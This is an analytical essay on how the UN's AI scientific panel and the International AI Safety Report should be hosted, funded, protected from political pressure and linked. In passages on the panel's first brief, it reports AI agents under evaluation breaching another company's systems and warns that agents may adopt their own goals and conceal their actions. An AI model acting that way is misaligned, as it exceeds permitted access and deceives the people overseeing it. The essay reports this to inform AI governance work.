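*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* made the fullest case for two bodies in August 2024, before the UN Panel existed. It argued that the goals of an assessment conflict. A narrow report on advanced AI can be produced quickly, but it frustrates countries that worry more about missing AI's benefits. A broad report may win those countries over, but it gives governments more to disagree about. Relying on peer-reviewed research keeps standards high but leaves out the newest data, which companies hold. The paper therefore proposed splitting the work between two bodies, though its 24 authors did not all agree on every point.

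The UN would produce a wide-ranging report every few years, and governments would help write it, as they do at the IPCC. The slow negotiation would serve a purpose by building relationships among officials and making them more willing to act on the report. Independent academics would write a second report at least once a year, covering only the risks of advanced AI. Governments could endorse its list of questions but would have no say over its findings.

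The annual report needed a permanent host, and the authors compared three candidates on four criteria: competence, independence, inclusion of many countries, and robustness, meaning the ability to keep working through political and commercial disputes. The OECD did well on competence, since it publishes technical reports every year, but only moderately on the rest. The International Science Council, a non-governmental organisation that coordinates scientific bodies around the world, did well on independence and inclusion but often raises money project by project. The Network of safety institutes got its best mark for robustness, because a small, technical group seemed unlikely to fall out badly.

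That mark now looks too high. The Network's members have since disagreed over its name and left it without a chair for months, and the White House has tried to delay the British institute's access to new models.

The paper advised against making the UN the host of the annual report, because the UN probably couldn't match the expertise of the British institute's staff, and because running a political process and a scientific one in the same institution might compromise the science. But if the world could have only one report, the paper concluded, a UN-led one would probably be the most viable.

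By April 2025 the UN's negotiators had a first draft of the resolution, and *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested how to develop it. Trager had also worked on the 2024 paper, but the new design dropped the slow UN report. A committee of 15 to 20 experts, none with current ties to industry or government, would write a report every year. Four working groups would supply material on AI's capabilities and risks, its wider impacts, access to the technology, and its use for the UN's development goals. Each group would have another 15 to 20 experts, including up to three with industry ties, and would report every six months.

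Governments would take part through an Advisory Council of 40 elected states, similar to the councils that oversee the UN's civil aviation and atomic energy agencies. The council would approve the choice of experts and the final report. Any state could add a footnote of dissent on its own, but changing the wording would take two-thirds of the council, or 27 states. The footnote is useful because it lets a government object without holding up the report. The approval vote is riskier, since any 14 states could prevent a two-thirds majority.

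The design would also have needed a large staff. Its committee and working groups would total 75 to 100 experts, who would produce eight half-yearly reports as well as the annual one. The UN Panel has 40 members and 21 borrowed staff, and produces one annual report and occasional briefs.

To connect the panel with the Safety Report, Morse and colleagues wanted the UK AI Security Institute to serve as vice-chair of the group on capabilities and risks, on behalf of the whole Network. They expected this to keep the two reports aligned and make them easier to integrate later.

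The UN University's brief came out in December 2025, four months after the resolution, so its recommendations concern how such panels should work. Velasco and colleagues want panels to stay independent and avoid prescribing policy, while giving governments findings they can use. They also recommend that panels draw on social science, local knowledge and companies' expertise, and develop new ways to handle the volume of evidence, which no longer comes mainly from journals. The brief compares three funding options without choosing one. The UN's regular budget is stable but keeps a panel small. Combining UN money with voluntary contributions lets a panel grow but makes it depend on donors. A trust fund is flexible but requires constant fundraising.

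The brief calls the choice of an independent AI panel "a good one". This praise comes from people close to the panel. Lucia Velasco heads AI policy at ODET, which coordinates the panel's staff, and the UN University employs the brief's three drafters. The brief's recommendations are sensible but so general that few governments would object to them.

### What the UN adopted and left out

It is unclear how much the negotiators used the two earlier papers, but the resolution matches parts of both. It provides for the annual report that Morse and colleagues wanted, with thematic briefs in place of their special reports. It leaves out the Advisory Council, the states' votes and footnotes, the ban on members with industry ties, and any post for the British institute. The panel's subject is broad, as the 2024 paper proposed, but governments rejected the slow report that they would have helped write.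 They created a fast panel led by scientists, close to the one the 2024 paper proposed for another organisation to run.

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* warned against a purely scientific process at the UN because it could dilute the material on AI's risks and also lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

The fear of dilution has not come true so far. On 21 September 2026 the panel published its first thematic brief. It covered an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the incident combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Researchers had long warned that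 these three conditions could lead to a loss of control.

The panel's members released an unedited version of the brief within months of the incident. In July they had named the environment, child safety and governance instruments as likely subjects for briefs, so they can evidently change their plans quickly. The panel's legitimacy is harder to judge, because governments have not yet had to decide whether to keep it.

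### Six arrangements on five tests

The table compares six arrangements on independence, legitimacy, speed, secure funding and access to technical evidence. The ratings reflect what each kind of body has done or, where no such body exists, what the nearest example has done.

| Arrangement | Independence | Legitimacy | Speed | Secure funding | Technical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One government's secretariat | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair | Good |
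| Secretariat that rotates among governments | Fair | Fair | Poor | Poor | Fair |
| United Nations | Fair | Good | Good | Poor | Poor |
| OECD | Fair | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Private foundation | Fair | Poor | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| Two linked bodies | Fair, or good with separate chairs | Good | Good | Fair | Good |

No single host does better than fair on independence, because each one depends on somebody.

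With one government, Britain's, as host, the Safety Report has been produced quickly, and its writers can draw on the host's tests. Its rules protect the text from officials, but no outside body enforces them. Many countries nominate reviewers, though one government picks the chair. A single minister could end the secretariat, even though the host institute's spending plan runs to 2030.

A **rotating secretariat** gets poor marks for speed and funding because it would have contracts and a budget to hand over, whereas the vacancy that Goo reported at the Network involved only a chair. Rotation would make the report look less like one country's project, but richer countries would probably host more often. Only some hosts would have testers who can examine unreleased models.

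The United Nations panel has good legitimacy because 117 states voted for its members and only two voted against. It has also been surprisingly fast. The members finished a preliminary report within four months of first meeting, and the brief on the OpenAI incident less than three months later.

No government approves the panel's text, but the UN has not published what the panel's donors gave or on what terms. The coordinating office, ODET, is short of secure money too. The Global Solutions Initiative's *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution Count* noted that the office had only a handful of posts and relied heavily on voluntary funding. The panel also lacks testers of its own. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, suggested in 2024 that the UN might do better to convene the safety institutes than to copy the IPCC. Such meetings could still help fill this gap.

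**The OECD** already publishes technical reports every year, and the 2026 Safety Report used research from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute for its scenarios of AI progress. It has also worked with leading AI companies on a framework for reporting how they manage risks, so it could ask them for data, though it does not test their models. Its 38 members usually decide by consensus, which dilutes each government's influence but gives each a veto. They could share the cost of an annual report, which would still have to compete with the OECD's other work. The OECD gets a poor mark for legitimacy because China is not a member and it has a reputation as a club of rich nations.

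**A private foundation** gets two of its poor marks because the nearest example, the social progress panel in Paris, lacks secure funding and a government audience. Companies have little reason to show such a body their unreleased models. The 2024 paper rated the International Science Council strong on independence, but a foundation working on AI deserves a lower mark because so much of the field's private money comes from the technology industry.

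With **two linked bodies**, the UN Panel can supply legitimacy and the Safety Report can pass on evidence from its host's testers. Each can publish without waiting for the other. Their combined funding is only moderately secure. Both budgets are insecure, but one body can carry on if the other closes.

### If the largest funder leaves

A reserve can delay cuts when a donor leaves. Suppose a body spends 5 million a year, in any currency, and one donor provides 40% of that, or 2 million. The body also has a pooled reserve of 2.5 million, enough for six months' spending. If the donor leaves, the body is short 2 million a year, and the reserve covers that gap for 15 months. Without the reserve, the body must start cutting spending in the first month.

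The rules for using the reserve matter as much as its size.

| After the donor leaves | Usable reserve | Gap per year | Months before cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pooled reserve | 0 | 2 million | 0 |
| Pooled reserve, all of it usable | 2.5 million | 2 million | 15 |
| The donor takes back 40% of the reserve | 1.5 million | 2 million | 9 |
| The body must keep three months' spending for an orderly closure | 1.25 million | 2 million | 7.5 |
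| All of it usable, and other donors give a quarter more | 2.5 million | 1.25 million | 24 |

Fifteen months is long enough to finish an annual report and look for another donor, but nine months may not be. A body should therefore insist that money paid into the reserve stays there, and its rules should let staff spend it without a new vote by governments. Otherwise, it could face a crisis like the IPCC's.

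Losing its main funder would disrupt the Safety Report more than it would the imaginary body, because that funder also employs most of the report's secretariat. If Britain withdrew, the report would lose those staff as well as the money, and another team would have to set up an office before it could continue the work. A rotating secretariat would have the same problem if its current host left, unless the next host could start early.

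At the UN, losing one of the panel's four donors would probably affect meetings and travel first, since UN bodies lend the staff. A serious shortfall in UN dues could be worse because it might force those bodies to recall staff. The OECD could spread a departing member's share among the others. A foundation with a single rich founder might depend on that person for much more than 40% of its money, and so have the least time to replace a lost donor.

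Two linked bodies could pool their reserves, which would help most if they had different donors. If each were like the imaginary one, together they would hold 5 million, enough to keep one of them running for 30 months after it lost its main donor. If the same donor left both, the money would last only 15 months.

### If the host changes its priorities

A host can change a report by changing what the staff work on, without editing the text. The British and American institutes have both changed direction since 2025. The UK government's promise to keep providing the Safety Report's secretariat would not prevent this, because a later government could give the work low priority without formally breaking the promise.

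Rotating the host limits how long a bad host can do damage, but it does not make bad hosts rarer. The body would still depend on one government at a time, and an election could change that government during its turn. Rotation would also take the work away from good hosts.

The next UN Secretary-General or the General Assembly's review could leave the panel with fewer staff. Cuts are a real possibility whoever is in charge. The Global Solutions Initiative describes UN80, a cost-saving programme under which the UN would move work away from New York and Geneva and cut many jobs.

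The OECD would change course more slowly, because its members need to agree. That would protect an established report but might prevent a new one. According to the 2024 Carnegie and Oxford paper, members were already dividing over how to approach advanced AI. A foundation's trustees, by contrast, could drop the subject at a single meeting, so a panel housed by a foundation would need a contract for several years, with money set aside to honour it.

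The two linked bodies are safest with different hosts, as they have now. If Britain handed long-term hosting of the Safety Report to the UN, one Secretary-General could cut the staff of both.

### If a finding angers a powerful state

Governments can undermine an assessment even after experts finish it. More than 400 experts worked on an international assessment of agricultural science between 2005 and 2008. Their reports criticised industrial farming, and the United States, Canada and Australia rejected the final version, as Velasco and colleagues recount. All three are large food exporters. The research was still available but could no longer serve as a shared account of the evidence.

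American and Chinese companies build almost all the leading general-purpose AI models, so those two governments are the most likely to take offence at a finding. Offending the United States would be awkward for Britain, whose testers rely on American companies for access to models. In September 2026 the White House asked two companies to withhold new models from those testers. The request had no known connection with the Safety Report, but it showed that Washington could restrict their access. The chair could still publish a finding that offended Washington, though the next edition might have weaker evidence.

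The UN Panel has already published one awkward finding. In its September brief, it examined an incident at an American company and warned that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions. The members released the brief as world leaders gathered in New York, seven months after the United States voted against appointing them. The United States cannot block the panel's text and has only one of 193 votes on the panel's future, but it could still delay its UN dues or press other governments to weaken the panel at the review.

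Because the United States belongs to the OECD and China does not, the United States could use the consensus rule against a report on American companies, but China could not do the same for Chinese ones. A rotating secretariat would be weakest when its host depended for trade or security on the state that a report had offended. A foundation is less exposed to diplomatic pressure, but its donors may own shares in the company concerned, and governments that never endorsed its work can easily ignore it.

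Two bodies that reach the same finding separately are harder to dismiss. At present, however, a critic can reply that Bengio chaired both.

Allowing dissenting footnotes gives an angry government a milder option than rejecting the whole report. The Safety Report already allows them, and Ireland's nominee used this right in the interim edition to object that its general tone was "excessively negative", according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. The report still came out, and Ireland was still taking part in 2026. Nobody knows whether a footnote would satisfy the United States or China on a matter they cared about more, but the UN Panel would give up little by offering states the same right.

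### The case for merging the two reports

The two reports overlap heavily. The 2026 Safety Report has eight chapters on particular risks, from criminal uses of AI-generated content to the loss of human autonomy. The preliminary report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI touches on all eight. Besides Bengio, two members of the UN Panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, served as senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report.

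The same small field also supplies the reviewers. Bengio and colleagues thank about 70 informal reviewers of the Safety Report, in addition to the formal ones. The UN Panel plans to consult more outside experts for its next report, and it will probably approach many of the same people. It already cites papers by Alan Chan, Kobi Hackenburg and Lewis Hammond, all informal reviewers of the Safety Report. Specialists who comment on two long drafts every year have less time for the research that both reports need.

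A merger would also help governments with few AI specialists, because they would have one text to read and one set of meetings to attend. And it would give the Safety Report the permanent home it lacks, under a mandate from the General Assembly instead of a British promise.

A merger would not save much money. If each of the Safety Report's 14 staff costs £100,000 a year, governments would save at most £1.4 million a year on staff, or a little under $2 million. The merged body would probably still need some of those staff, which would reduce the saving.

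### The case for keeping both

A merged body would have one host and one budget, and governments could close it with one decision. Suppose, for illustration, that any such body has a one-in-five chance of closing within five years. With two bodies whose troubles are unrelated, the chance of having no assessment at all falls to one in 25. The true figure would be higher, and would rise the more the two bodies share, because the loss of Bengio or a hostile American campaign could damage both at once.

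A panel's capture by a donor or host is harder to notice than its closure. If either persuaded the only panel to soften a finding, governments would have no second assessment to compare it with. A merged report would also depend more on the UN's weak finances, and its writers might lose their close contact with the British testers. According to the 2024 paper, expertise like the testers' would be hard to rebuild inside the UN.

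Still, a second report is a check on the first only if its authors reach their own judgement. The UN Panel already relies on the Safety Report for several findings, so both reports could repeat the same mistake.

### Divide the subject, or compete?

The Safety Report's team tried to divide the subject by narrowing the 2026 edition, but the UN Panel still took up frontier risks. Its first brief was about loss of control, which has a full chapter in the Safety Report. The panel's mandate covers AI's risks as well as its opportunities, so its members could hardly have ignored a serious incident just because another report might cover it.

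A strict division would also leave only one assessor for each subject. Nobody else would check the Safety Report's findings on frontier risks, and nobody would cover those risks if the report closed. The division would reduce the demands on reviewers, but it would give up much of the protection that comes from having two bodies.

Open rivalry would provide the best check. If two teams studied the same evidence and disagreed, governments would learn how uncertain it was. But governments might also quote whichever report suited them, and reviewers would have to do everything twice. A report can also have influence without a rivalry or even a formal tie. The Carnegie and Oxford paper cites the Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change commissioned by the British government. The UN drew on it, and both benefited.

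On balance, the two bodies should overlap on a few of the gravest risks and divide most of the rest. They could reasonably both cover loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons, because a mistaken finding on any of these could do serious harm. Each body would assess that evidence separately, with its own chair and reviewers, and the two would then publish a short joint note on where they differed and why. The UN Panel would lead on jobs, rights, children and development, and the Safety Report on the technical details of AI capabilities and safeguards. The UN would still fully cover the subjects of three of the Safety Report's eight risk chapters, but a second opinion on them seems worth the duplication.

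Under this plan, someone would have to replace Bengio in one of his two posts, and few people have his standing with both scientists and ministers. Governments would also have to keep paying for two secretariats when many UN bodies are short of money. If they were willing to pay for only one, the UN Panel would have the better claim, because far more countries accept it. It would then need secure funding and technical staff much more urgently than it does now.

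### How to link them without tying them together

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* suggests a memorandum of understanding in which the UN would formally request the independent report each year as material for its own. The two bodies could also send observers to each other's meetings and hold joint events. The authors warn against making one report wait for the other, since a delay at the UN would then hold up both. They also recommend sharing advisers, experts or staff, but the two bodies already share so many that they now need a limit.

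The two bodies would do better to share access to company data. The 2024 paper proposes trusted intermediaries that would collect confidential test results and usage figures from AI companies, remove sensitive details and pass the rest to scientists. The safety institutes could do this. If one intermediary served both bodies, companies would not have to answer the same request twice, and the two teams could still interpret the data differently.

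Spacing the two reports further apart would help reviewers most. The last two full editions of the Safety Report came out in January and February, and the UN Panel's next report is due in May 2027. If the Safety Report keeps to that schedule, many experts will receive both drafts within a few months of each other. Its team could publish in the autumn instead. Governments would then get a new assessment about every six months, an interval the Royal Society mentioned as a possibility in 2024, but the report might miss the AI summits that have given it an audience.
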